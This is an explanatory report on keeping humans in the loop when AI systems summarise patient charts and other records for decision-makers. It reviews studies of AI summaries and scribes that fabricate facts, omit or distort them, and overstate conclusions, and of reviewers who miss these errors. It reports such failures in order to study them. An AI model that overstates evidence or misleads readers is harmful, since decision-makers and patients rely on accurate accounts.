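# Human-in-the-loop design for AI systems that summarise information for decision-makers

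## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop when an AI prepares the information?

Many doctors, caseworkers, analysts and officials make important decisions using records too long for them to read in full, such as patient charts, case files, interviews and reports. A synthesis system is an AI system that finds, selects and condenses information from these original materials, called source records, for the person who must decide. Most new systems use a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. The usual safeguard against a system's mistakes is to keep a human in the loop, which means that a person must act on each case before the output takes effect.

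A hospital doctor might have ten minutes to prepare for a new patient, a 71-year-old woman with chest pain whose chart holds about 95,000 words of notes. Reading them all at 250 words a minute would take more than six hours. Charts of this size are ordinary. Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, measured the length of the notes on file at 730,968 emergency visits to a large American health system. For patients admitted to general wards in 2022, the median was 95,411 words. Across all emergency visits that year, the median was 58,662 words, up from 1,735 in 2006, and at nearly one visit in five the notes were longer than *Moby Dick*. Emergency doctors have a few minutes at most to look through the notes.

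A doctor reads a one-page AI summary covering a patient's heart failure, diabetes and current drugs, then orders a CT scan with contrast dye. A 2020 note in the patient's chart records that this dye once sent the patient into shock, but nobody copied the reaction into the allergy list, and the summary omits it.

The patient is fictional, but a real synthesis system can lose such a note during any of its five tasks: retrieving, selecting, condensing, ordering and presenting information.

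### From chart to page

Retrieval comes first because a whole chart is often too long, and usually too costly, to feed to a language model at once. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in Scout, a synthesis system that Duke University's hospitals opened to 8,306 staff accounts in July 2026. The doctor types a task, such as summarising an admission, and can set a time range and add further kinds of data. Scout then searches notes, laboratory results, medications, and pathology and imaging notes in several rounds, and typically returns an answer in about 40 seconds.

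The time range alone can determine whether a record is left out of the search. In May 2026, 31.7% of Scout tasks searched the patient's entire history. By July, Duke had replaced that option with a two-year window, which excludes the 2020 note about the dye. One likely motive was cost, since an all-time search had a median cost of $1.51 in model fees, compared with $0.13 for a 30-day search.

Even inside the window, a search engine must rank passages by relevance to a query. Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, explain that most engines either score passages by the query words they contain or compare numerical representations of meaning. A query about chest pain shares few words with a note about a bad reaction in the scanning suite, so an engine that scores by words may rank that note low.

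Selection narrows the material further, and designers often do it in advance. In the study *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, the model received only certain types of note from the patient's most recent hospital stay, averaging about 5,600 words per case. This was a sensible guess about which part of the patient's history matters, but the designers made it before they knew who the patient was.

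The model then condenses the information. *The Daily Dose* (2026) describes a system that writes a short narrative about each patient before a radiation oncology appointment. Its prompt, the model's standing written instructions, specifies which kinds of record to fetch and which disease measures to include. For prostate cancer, these measures are the trend in a blood marker called PSA, the tumour's grade and a standard risk category. Whoever wrote the prompt decided that the narrative should always include those measures, while anything else appears only if the model happens to include it.

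Condensing can also introduce three kinds of error. A fabrication is a statement that nothing in the source record supports. An omission is a fact in the source record that matters to the decision but is missing from the summary. A distortion is a change in the strength, certainty, scope or emphasis of what the record says, as when "possible reaction to dye, patient also septic" becomes "dye allergy".

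The order of a summary affects its content as well as its layout. Roberts and colleagues describe a common format that gives a separate history for each of the patient's diagnoses. An old dye reaction belongs to none of the current diagnoses, so the format has no obvious place for it. A reader with ten minutes will also give the top of the page more attention than the bottom.

How a summary is presented determines what the reader can check. Scout gives each claim a source link, which opens the passage the claim is based on. A designer could also show the dates and record types that the search covered. If the search had left out four-fifths of the chart, a line such as "notes from December 2024 onwards" at the top of the page would at least let the doctor know. Without that line, the doctor couldn't tell from the summary whether it covered two years or a lifetime.

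### In, on and over the loop

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where a person must prevent unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where a person must authorise consequential actions; and to machine learning, where people's responses become training data. The person's role differs in each field, which helps explain why the phrase is so ambiguous.

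Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop by what happens if that person does nothing. The person is in the loop if the process then produces no decision, as when a caseworker must sign each benefit decision. The person is on the loop if the process carries on by default but they can step in to stop or change the result, as when a supervisor watches decisions go out and can recall one.

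Some writers add a third position, "over the loop", for people who set a system's purpose and limits and review its results in bulk without handling individual cases. Baum and Laux treat both activities as more remote forms of being on the loop. The EU's 2019 guidelines, which *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) follows, use a related term, "human in command", for the person who holds ultimate authority over the system. Duke exercised this kind of authority when it decided to replace the all-time search, and that decision limited what every doctor in the loop could find.

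Baum and Laux point out that whether the doctor with the summary is in the loop depends on which process one means. She is in the loop for the treatment decision, since no scan happens until she orders it, but she is at most on the loop for preparing the summary. Retrieval, selection and condensing all ran before she saw anything, and she can correct the result only if she opens the links or the chart. An organisation can therefore truthfully describe her as in the loop even though nobody has checked the step where the error occurred.

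Requiring a person's approval does not guarantee careful review. Baum and Laux argue that a person who clicks "approve" on every case without real judgement is in the loop but provides no oversight. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare careless use of the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because it suggests a safety that many deployed systems lack.

### Four stages of automation

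An older model shows where synthesis systems fit. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. An autopilot heavily automates the last stage. A program that recommends a drug automates the third and leaves the fourth to the doctor.

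Synthesis systems belong to the first two stages. They acquire information by retrieving and selecting it, and they analyse it by condensing and ordering it. Scout fits this description closely, since it neither diagnoses nor recommends treatment. Such systems automate less of the decision than one that issues verdicts, because a person still has to reach the conclusion, but they can automate everything that informs the decision to a very high degree. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguished highlighting, which leaves the raw data in view, from filtering, which may remove it. A one-page summary of a 300-page chart is an extreme case of filtering.

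### Nothing to compare it with

The central difficulty is that the AI filters the evidence a person would use to check it. A radiologist who receives an AI's verdict on a scan can also look at the scan, and a judge who receives a score for the risk of reoffending also has the case file and the defendant. Both can compare the machine's conclusion with evidence they received separately. For a doctor who reads an AI summary of a patient's records, the summary is both the output she should check and most of her evidence about the patient's past. She can still test it against her medical knowledge, the examination and the patient's own account, which will catch some errors but will not reveal a dye reaction that the summary omitted and the patient has forgotten.

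Baum and Laux describe this dependence by asking whether the person could have formed the same judgement by independent means. The judge could, but a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality display could not. The doctor could in principle, by reading the chart, but not in ten minutes. Baum and Laux argue that effective oversight needs an assessment at least partly independent of the system, and that relying on the system's own representations to think erodes this independence.

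The problem is worse for omissions than for unsupported claims. Roberts and colleagues call claims that the patient's data do not support errors of precision, and important facts left out errors of recall. A reader can check a suspect claim by following its source link, but an omitted fact has no link to follow. Roberts and colleagues find no remedy for omissions except reading the full record, which would defeat the purpose of the tool. That conclusion is a little too strong, since a second, independent search could recover some of what the first one missed.

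Clinicians may not have the risk of omissions in mind. In eight interviews from a continuing study by Roberts and colleagues, every clinician raised fabrication as a worry, but none had thought seriously about omissions until the interviewer asked. Eight people are too few to generalise from, and the researchers know of no large study of the harm that omissions cause. They add that such a study would be hard to do for the same reason that omissions are hard to notice.

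### Words for trusting too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or to overlook what the output lacks, without enough checking. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person acts on output that is wrong, as when the doctor withholds a blood thinner because the summary includes a bleed that never happened. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because nothing in the output prompted them to, as with the dye. (A gap in a summary is also called an omission, and it often causes this kind of error.) Mitchell and colleagues also warn of anchoring, in which people agree more readily with an AI's answer when they see it before forming their own.

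Over-reliance means accepting AI output when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance means accepting it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. These definitions suit a system that gives one answer per case. But a summary might contain eighteen accurate claims, one distortion and one fabrication, so it would be a mistake to accept or reject the whole thing. Appropriate reliance on a summary requires judging each claim separately and allowing for the possibility that relevant claims are missing.

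Keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee complementarity, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, a review of the research in the psychology magazine In-Mind, looks at tasks such as baggage screening and face matching. It reports that when the AI is more accurate than the person, the pair tends to do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. This finding does not apply directly to systems that summarise information, because a summary leaves the decision open and there is often no "AI alone" result to compare with the pair's.

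### What meaningful oversight would require

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, considers human oversight meaningful when it improves decisions and is more than a formality. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts four conditions from the computer scientist Sarah Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs a means to intervene, access to the relevant information, the agency to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS adds practical requirements such as training and enough time.

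The doctor needs access to the source record. Mitchell and colleagues write that a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if that person "can independently see into the loop". A summary that gives her no way to check the chart does not meet that condition. Links help, but she also needs to be able to search the chart herself, because links lead only to passages the system has already chosen.

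She needs time to check the summary. If a page contains twenty linked claims and each takes thirty seconds to verify, checking them takes the whole ten minutes and leaves her no time to think about the patient. An employer that counts on the summary to save those minutes cannot also count on her to use them for checking. How much checking is reasonable depends on the stakes. The EDPS (2026) advises more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is high and allows lighter arrangements where it is low.

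To be competent, she has to know enough medicine to see that a claim is odd, and enough about the system to know, for example, that it searches only two years.

The person in the loop needs the authority to disagree with the system in practice. The EDPS cites Poland's public employment service, which used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort jobseekers into three categories of support. Advisers could formally override the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides.

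Finally, she needs a real chance of noticing the error. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), error detection depends partly on the overseer's ability and partly on how detectable the error is. Researchers can measure this chance with a planted-error study, in which they put known errors into AI output and count how many the reviewers catch. Developers try to raise it with an LLM judge, a language model that checks another model's output. Of the five demands, this is the one an employer cannot meet by giving its staff more support. A senior doctor with plenty of time, full authority to overrule the summary and a working link behind every sentence could still miss the dye reaction, because no sentence in the summary mentions the dye.

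## What do AI summaries get wrong, and how often?

The missed dye reaction was an omission. Evaluations of real systems have also found fabrications, distortions and a fourth kind of error, inaccuracy, in which the system misstates a fact from the source record. The frequency of these errors is harder to establish. In one study, 28% or 97% of the same AI-written clinical notes had at least one error, depending on how strict a standard the reviewer applied.

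### Four kinds of error

Many of the best-documented cases come from AI scribes, which summarise medical consultations as clinical notes. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations. In one consultation, a patient with chest pain was asked about allergies, and the reply was inaudible on the recording. A scribe's note listed a definite aspirin allergy. This fabrication could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Two of the scribes also wrote physical examination findings into the notes of telephone calls.

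Other fabrications add false details to true information. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) describes a summary by OpenAI's GPT-4 that gave "worsening control" as the reason for an increase in a patient's diabetes drug. The dose was increased only because the patient tolerated the starting dose. The blood test that could have shown worsening control had not yet been done.

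A plain inaccuracy is often a single wrong number or name. A doctor in the scribe study prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave half that dose. Another note listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug, instead of the ibuprofen that a patient took for menstrual cramps.

AI summaries can leave out important information. For *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026), Kahl, Frieden and colleagues asked physicians at UC San Diego to try a summary tool inside their hospital's record system. One physician pointed out that a summary didn't mention that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although one of the notes it summarised did. In the scribe study, a clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the advice but left out the diagnosis.

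In the San Diego evaluation, one summary also clearly distorted the severity of a patient's aortic stenosis (a narrowing of a heart valve), though the direction is uncertain. Kahl and colleagues write in their discussion that "moderate" became "severe", which might prompt unnecessary treatment. But according to the physician's comment they quote, "severe" in the cardiology note became "moderate" in the summary, which might delay necessary treatment. The quoted comment is the more direct evidence. Scribes often distort in another way, by recording plans as facts. One note recorded a heart tracing as done when the patient still had to book it, and another listed two antibiotics as prescribed when the doctor had offered a choice between them.

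Errors about time fall between inaccuracy and distortion. In early tests for *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, the model attributed old test results to the current visit and presented long-standing conditions as new complaints. Adding worked examples to the prompt reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. A reader who checked only whether the chart mentioned a test result would not notice that the summary had assigned it to the wrong visit.

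Researchers define these types of error differently, so counts by type are hard to compare across studies. Kahl and colleagues counted the valve error as a hallucination, the field's usual word for a fabrication, while Fox and colleagues put plans written up as facts under "wrong output".

### One note in three

The scribe study is the most thorough count so far of errors in products already on the market. Its consultations were recorded UK primary care appointments between real clinicians and actors playing patients, American outpatient encounters, and 40 scenarios that the researchers wrote. One scribe produced two versions of each note, which brought the total to 565 notes.

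Fox and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Opus 5, compare every note with its transcript twelve times. Eleven passes each targeted one known type of failure, such as wrong doses or missing facts, and the twelfth covered anything else. The passes produced 13,678 possible errors, of which the model rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each one, and a third settled their disagreements. This left 618 findings from 177 notes, or 31.3% of all notes (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Many of these findings were duplicates from different passes, and the researchers estimated that there were about 265 distinct errors.

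Two clinicians then checked samples of the findings without knowing which ones the AI panel had verified. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 verified findings, and a clinician from outside the team upheld 12 of 12. The high agreement is reassuring about false alarms, but the same clinicians also accepted all 13 of the rejected findings that the researchers had mixed in. Either the AI panel rejected many real errors or clinicians tend to agree when shown a possible mistake, and the samples are too small to tell which.

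The test was also harder than normal use because the scribes had no access to patient records. When a recording left a patient's name or sex unclear, they often made one up. One note called a patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. Many hospitals would fill in these details automatically. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with a verified error drops to 24.8%.

The rates for the three products ranged from 21% to 42%. Fox and colleagues decline to rank the products, because two received audio and the third received transcripts, and because the gaps between their rates depended heavily on the review standard.

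### Why published rates differ so much

The review standard mattered more than anything else the researchers varied. They gave 1,295 of the possible errors, from 115 notes, back to the stricter of the two reviewing models with a new instruction. The model had originally been told to refute a finding wherever it could defensibly do so. It was now told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing the note. The share of findings it upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, and the share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Changing the reviewer also had an effect, since the other developer's model flagged 54.8% of the notes under the original strict instruction.

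Neither end of that range is the true error rate. The strict figure is more useful to a hospital for judging danger, and the lenient one for estimating how much editing its doctors will have to do. Many published figures depend on a similar unstated threshold. For example, the UK Home Office removed 9% of the AI summaries from an asylum pilot, but that figure could only include summaries with faults that someone had noticed and thought serious enough to justify removal.

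Error rates also depend on whether errors are counted per sentence or per note. Fox and colleagues cite a project in which 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences in AI-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences. According to Kahl and colleagues, the sentences came from 450 notes, or about 29 per note. If the hallucinations were scattered at random, roughly 35% of the notes would contain at least one. They probably cluster in the worse notes, so the real share would be lower, but 1.47% of sentences is much closer to the figure of one note in three than it looks.

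A study that only checks a summary's sentences against the source record will miss omissions. Fox and colleagues compare their own scribe audit with others that did look for omissions. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in those audits, but only 23.1% in the 2026 study.

The scribes still left facts out, and the search for missing facts produced 1,284 candidates, the most of the eleven targeted searches. But the reviewing models upheld only 6.1% of these, compared with 24.6% of suspected fabrications. A reviewer can settle a suspected fabrication by checking whether the statement is in the transcript. To confirm an omission, the reviewer has to decide that the missing fact belonged in the note, and a reviewer told to refute whatever it can will usually find a reason why it didn't. When the researchers examined 40 rejected omissions, they found that 65% were rejected because the reviewers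 considered the fact immaterial or outside the scope of the note. Another 25% were rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, perhaps under a heading where no one would look for it.

If suspected omissions had been verified at the same rate as suspected fabrications, that search would have yielded about 315 verified findings instead of 78, and omission would have been the largest category. The gap with earlier work also nearly disappears when omissions are measured per note. In the 2026 study, 15.4% of notes had at least one verified omission, compared with 18% in an earlier pilot where physicians assessed their own AI-drafted notes.

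Physicians in the San Diego evaluation also reported omissions far more often than false information. Ten physicians commented on 147 summaries, and the researchers counted 46 reports of missing information and 5 of fabricated or wrong information. Praise was the most common type of comment, with 71 instances. These counts include only what physicians noticed and wrote down, so they are a poor measure of the true rate of either error. They probably understate omissions, which are harder to notice.

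The tool in that evaluation also used an old model, the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023. It could handle only 8,192 tokens (roughly 6,000 words) for the notes and the summary together, a small fraction of a typical inpatient's chart. Physicians raised technical limits of this kind 27 times, and one complained that only two notes would fit. Newer models can take in far more text, which should prevent omissions that occur because the system never read the note. It may not prevent cases like the transplant assessment, where the tool had the note but left the fact out. Kahl and colleagues suspect that part of the problem was the tool's use of a single fixed prompt for both emergency doctors and family doctors, who need different facts.

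Automated checking is also poor at detecting omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary LLM judges did little better than chance at telling a note with a missing fact from a complete one.

### Lost caveats

Distortions are hard to count because each statement can usually be traced to a real passage in the source. In the largest attempt to count them, *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Royal Society Open Science, 2025), Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 AI summaries from ten models with the original abstracts and articles.

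One abstract reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by Meta's Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the dose, the duration and the comparison with a placebo.

Peters and Chin-Yee measured how often AI summaries overgeneralise by looking for three changes in wording: turning a finding about a particular group into a general statement, moving a result from the past tense into the present, and turning a description into a recommendation. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this sort. So did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the same abstracts, 89 of Llama 3.3's and 31 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Most of the models did worse when told to avoid inaccuracies. ChatGPT-4o's count rose from 65 to 80, although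 Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell to 24.

Peters and Chin-Yee measured departures from the original wording and did not assess whether the broader claims were false. Their method counts changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" as an overgeneralisation, though few doctors would treat a patient differently because of the change in tense. Omitting the 26-week limit is more serious, but the method counts both changes equally.

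All ten models are now out of date. The closest thing to a retest on 2026 models is *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), although it is a different kind of test. It studied systems that search for many documents and write a report with citations. For each main conclusion in a report, one AI agent collected supporting evidence from the cited documents while another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted the conclusion. An LLM judge then scored how far the conclusion overstated the evidence, from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant a material overstatement.

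OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol materially overstated 27% of its conclusions on the largest of the four sets of questions, compared with just over half for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Google's Gemini Deep Research. The true rates may be somewhat lower, because a human annotator who scored a sample of 73 conclusions agreed with only 62% of the judge's findings of material overstatement. Even so, the problem clearly persists in newer models.

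Part of the cause was that the systems opened few of the documents they cited. GPT-5.6 Luna, a sister model of Sol, opened 19% of them, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. They worked mostly from the short extracts that a search engine returns, which seldom include a study's limitations. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full documents and instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. Material overstatements fell from 29% to 12% of Luna's conclusions and from 61% to 25% of Sonnet's. Providing only the documents or only the instructions had a much smaller effect. That may help explain why simply asking for accuracy failed in the earlier study, though those models did have the full text.

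A lost caveat matters only if it changes what the reader decides. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with financial documents, using two AI models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, as the decision-makers instead of people. Each model read a section of a company's quarterly filing, or the transcript of a call with investors, and judged whether the outlook was bearish, neutral or bullish. It then judged the outlook again from a summary about 4% as long.

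With a simple summarising prompt, the judgement changed for 31.5% of the filings and 24.9% of the calls. Some of that is noise, since the models' judgements also changed in 7.0% and 5.7% of cases when they read the original again, but the rest came from the summaries. Facts that put a headline result in context, such as caveats and comparisons, made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. When Lee and colleagues put the missing context back, 37% of the changed judgements on filings returned to the original judgement. Adding the same number of random or routine facts reversed only 16% to 19%. With a prompt that included an instruction to keep context, the judgement changed for only 21.2% of filings, but there was little difference for calls.

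The experiment shows that a summary can look accurate and still alter the evidence enough to change the same reader's conclusion. The new conclusion is not always worse. Human analysts may also change their minds less often than the reader in the experiment, because they know other things about the company and may notice that a caveat is missing.

### People make these errors too

Doctors also leave things out and make mistakes when they summarise a chart, so an AI error rate means little without a human rate for comparison. Four studies have compared doctors and AI directly. Shemtob and colleagues had British family doctors and GPT-4 each summarise 70 simulated patient records in about 100 words. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared summaries of 100 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The emergency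 department study, also at UCSF, compared one-sentence summaries of 99 patients. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from outpatient appointments.

| What they summarised | Accuracy (AI / human) | Completeness (AI / human) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 simulated family-practice records | 11 / 12 inaccuracies in total | AI less likely to omit important facts |
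| 100 hospital stays | 2.91 / 1.82 errors per summary, including omissions | 3.72 / 4.13 out of 5 |
| 99 emergency patients | 4.18 / 3.40 out of 5 | 3.69 / 3.25 out of 5 |
| 18 outpatient appointments | 4.67 / 4.83 out of 5 | 4.56 / 3.94 out of 5 |

The AI did better on completeness in three of the four comparisons, which is surprising because omissions are so often the main error in the audits. One explanation is length. The AI summaries of family-practice records included more, and raters agreed that a summary was free of superfluous material only 40.5% of the time, against 91.9% for the doctors' versions. By contrast, the AI's discharge summaries were more concise than the physicians' and less complete. A summary that includes nearly everything omits little but saves the reader less time.

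Each comparison has a flaw that could have biased the result. The British raters were not supposed to know who had written each summary, but they guessed correctly about 90% of the time, and their fellow raters had written the human summaries. They rated the human summaries slightly higher overall, at 7.39 out of 10 against 7.00 for the AI summaries. In the emergency study, the bias favoured the AI. Reviewers checked both summaries against the same hospital notes that the AI had worked from, so anything a doctor had learned at the bedside looked unsupported. The researchers therefore treat the AI's measured lead as a likely upper limit on its true lead.

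The discharge study is the best guide to harm, because its 22 physician reviewers rated how dangerous each error might be. Individual AI errors were about as serious as physician errors, but more frequent. On a scale from 0 to 7, the average potential for harm was 0.84 for an AI summary and 0.36 for a physician's. One AI summary reached the level at which permanent harm was possible, and no physician's summary did.

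People overstate findings less than AI does. Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the original articles, while the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts'. But these experts were specialists writing carefully for other specialists. A press office might have done worse, and a doctor skimming a chart between patients doesn't work under those conditions. The emergency study comes closest to that doctor's situation, because physicians wrote its human summaries in the middle of a shift. It is also the study in which the AI did best.

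## Why do reviewers miss errors in AI summaries?

In one experiment, doctors missed about two-thirds of the flawed AI drafts they reviewed. Even an AI summary without errors can change someone's mind, because the person reads it first or because it changes the tone of the original.

### Influence without a false statement

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested how reading order affected 278 American adults. Participants imagined buying four Amazon products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. For each product, they read the seller's description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four of the reviews, in either order. After reading each one, they rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales. The researchers edited Amazon's AI summaries to make a positive and a negative version of each, covering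 the same features.

On average, a summary moved people's feelings about a product 0.64 points towards the summary's sentiment. The researchers' estimates imply a shift of about 0.9 points when people read the summary before the reviews and 0.4 when they read it after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, and people moved further towards the reviews when the reviews contradicted the summary. So reviews could correct a first impression formed from a summary much more than a summary could change one formed from reviews.

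That is reassuring only if people then read the source. Every participant in the experiment did, because the survey showed it to them. A doctor with ten minutes to prepare also reads the summary first, but may not have time to read the notes that could correct it.

Participants also seemed to underestimate how much the summaries had influenced them. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful than the summary even though the summary had changed their rating more. The opposite happened in only about 5% of cases. The 28% is probably too high as a measure of unnoticed influence, because helpfulness isn't quite the same as influence and whatever people read first has more room to change their opinion. The edited summaries were also more one-sided than Amazon's real ones.

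Summaries can also mislead by changing the tone of the original. An early version of *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a long, mixed review of a Samsung tablet. The buyer called it fun, light and attractive, but returned it because of poor storage. The summary by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 kept one clause of praise and several complaints. An AI classifier labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. A reader who checked the summary line by line would find support for every line, despite this distortion.

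The final version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, added an experiment on shoppers. Seventy people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*. Those who read summaries chose to buy in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. This makes summary readers about 60% more likely to buy, not "32% more likely" as the paper puts it, because 32 is the difference in percentage points.

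The experiment shows that people follow a badly distorted summary when they have nothing to compare it with, but it does not show the effect of a typical summary. In their replies to peer reviewers, Alessa and colleagues explain that they used summaries that had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review positive. In the early version, only about 4% of the Amazon summaries did that. More often, a summary turned a positive review neutral, which might put buyers off.

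### What doctors missed

Planted-error studies test more directly whether people catch mistakes. In one, Biro and colleagues (npj Digital Medicine, 2025) gave 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages each, with AI-drafted replies to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors were reviewing replies rather than summaries, but they were in the loop in the same sense because no reply went out until they approved it.

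PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a digest of the study for clinicians, reports that the doctors missed an average of 66.6% of the four flawed drafts. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each flawed draft, and only one doctor corrected all four. Even so, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

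The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited, according to the medical reference service epocrates. They missed the errors in about two-thirds of the flawed drafts, so in roughly a quarter a doctor must have edited the draft and still left the error in. A hospital that treats edits as evidence of careful review would wrongly count many of the drafts with missed errors as carefully reviewed.

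The study was small, and because every doctor worked from AI drafts, it doesn't show how many mistakes the same doctors would have made writing the replies themselves.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. About 70% of physicians in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

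Three assessors, who did not know which group each physician was in, scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

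These averages cover all six patients, although the advice was bad for only three. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, the adjusted drop in the affected cases was about 28 points.

The researchers attribute the drop to automation bias, but that may explain only part of it. The control group had correct advice, which probably raised its scores. A physician who spotted and ignored all the bad advice would still have lacked that help. Separating the effect of being misled from the effect of lacking good advice would require a third group working without AI.

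The trial shows that physicians can still be misled by bad advice after 20 hours of training. It had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether the training helped at all. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial by the same team, in which 72 AI-trained physicians saw similarly flawed advice. Those who also saw accuracy ratings for the advice scored 7.6 points higher.

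### How over-reliance looks on screen

Recording how people work can show what they were doing when they missed an error, which their final answers don't show. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 participants, mostly students, as they used a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers had planted plausible false information in the chatbot's answers and measured over-reliance by how much of it ended up in each participant's work.

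The summarising task is the closest to a doctor's situation, because participants had the article and the chatbot side by side on screen and could check every claim against the source.

Across the three tasks, people who relied too heavily on the chatbot tended to start without reading the task, copy and paste often, and keep returning to the chatbot's answers. They also jumped between whole sections or prominent landmarks on the page. People who relied on it less read the task carefully at the start and moved through the text in smaller steps, often editing what they had pasted.

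Some participants doubted a false claim the chatbot had made, asked the chatbot about it, and then accepted it. A doctor who suspects that a summary is wrong could similarly ask the system that wrote it instead of opening the chart.

These patterns are correlations, so copying and pasting may cause people to miss errors, or people who have already decided to trust the chatbot may paste more. The time limit also encouraged reliance, because the researchers made the task hard enough that participants would need the chatbot to finish.

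### Fluency, anchoring and time pressure

Reviewers probably miss some errors because AI text is fluent throughout. An abbreviation or a question mark in a colleague's hurried note can warn the reader that the writer was unsure, but a language model can write a fabricated allergy in the same polished prose as a real one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, says it is plausible that fluency makes automation bias worse, but that the studies it covers had not tested this directly.

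There is better evidence for anchoring. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgement. This is consistent with the shopping experiment and suggests that expertise does not remove the effect of order. Anchoring is especially hard to avoid with a summary, since people use one because they have not yet read the records.

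Time pressure makes checking harder to justify. Researchers at New York University found that AI drafts cut about 20 seconds from the time clinicians took to answer a patient's message, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. Spending an extra 30 seconds checking each draft would erase that saving. Dartmouth researchers found that editing a draft can take longer than writing the reply from scratch, as *AI-drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time* reports. The planted-error studies offer only indirect evidence about time pressure, because none compared hurried reviewers with unhurried ones.

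People may also make less effort once a machine has offered an answer. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites aviation research by Skitka and colleagues suggesting that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or think through what they have. It also describes a study of heart tracings that a computer had misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

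### When errors are rare

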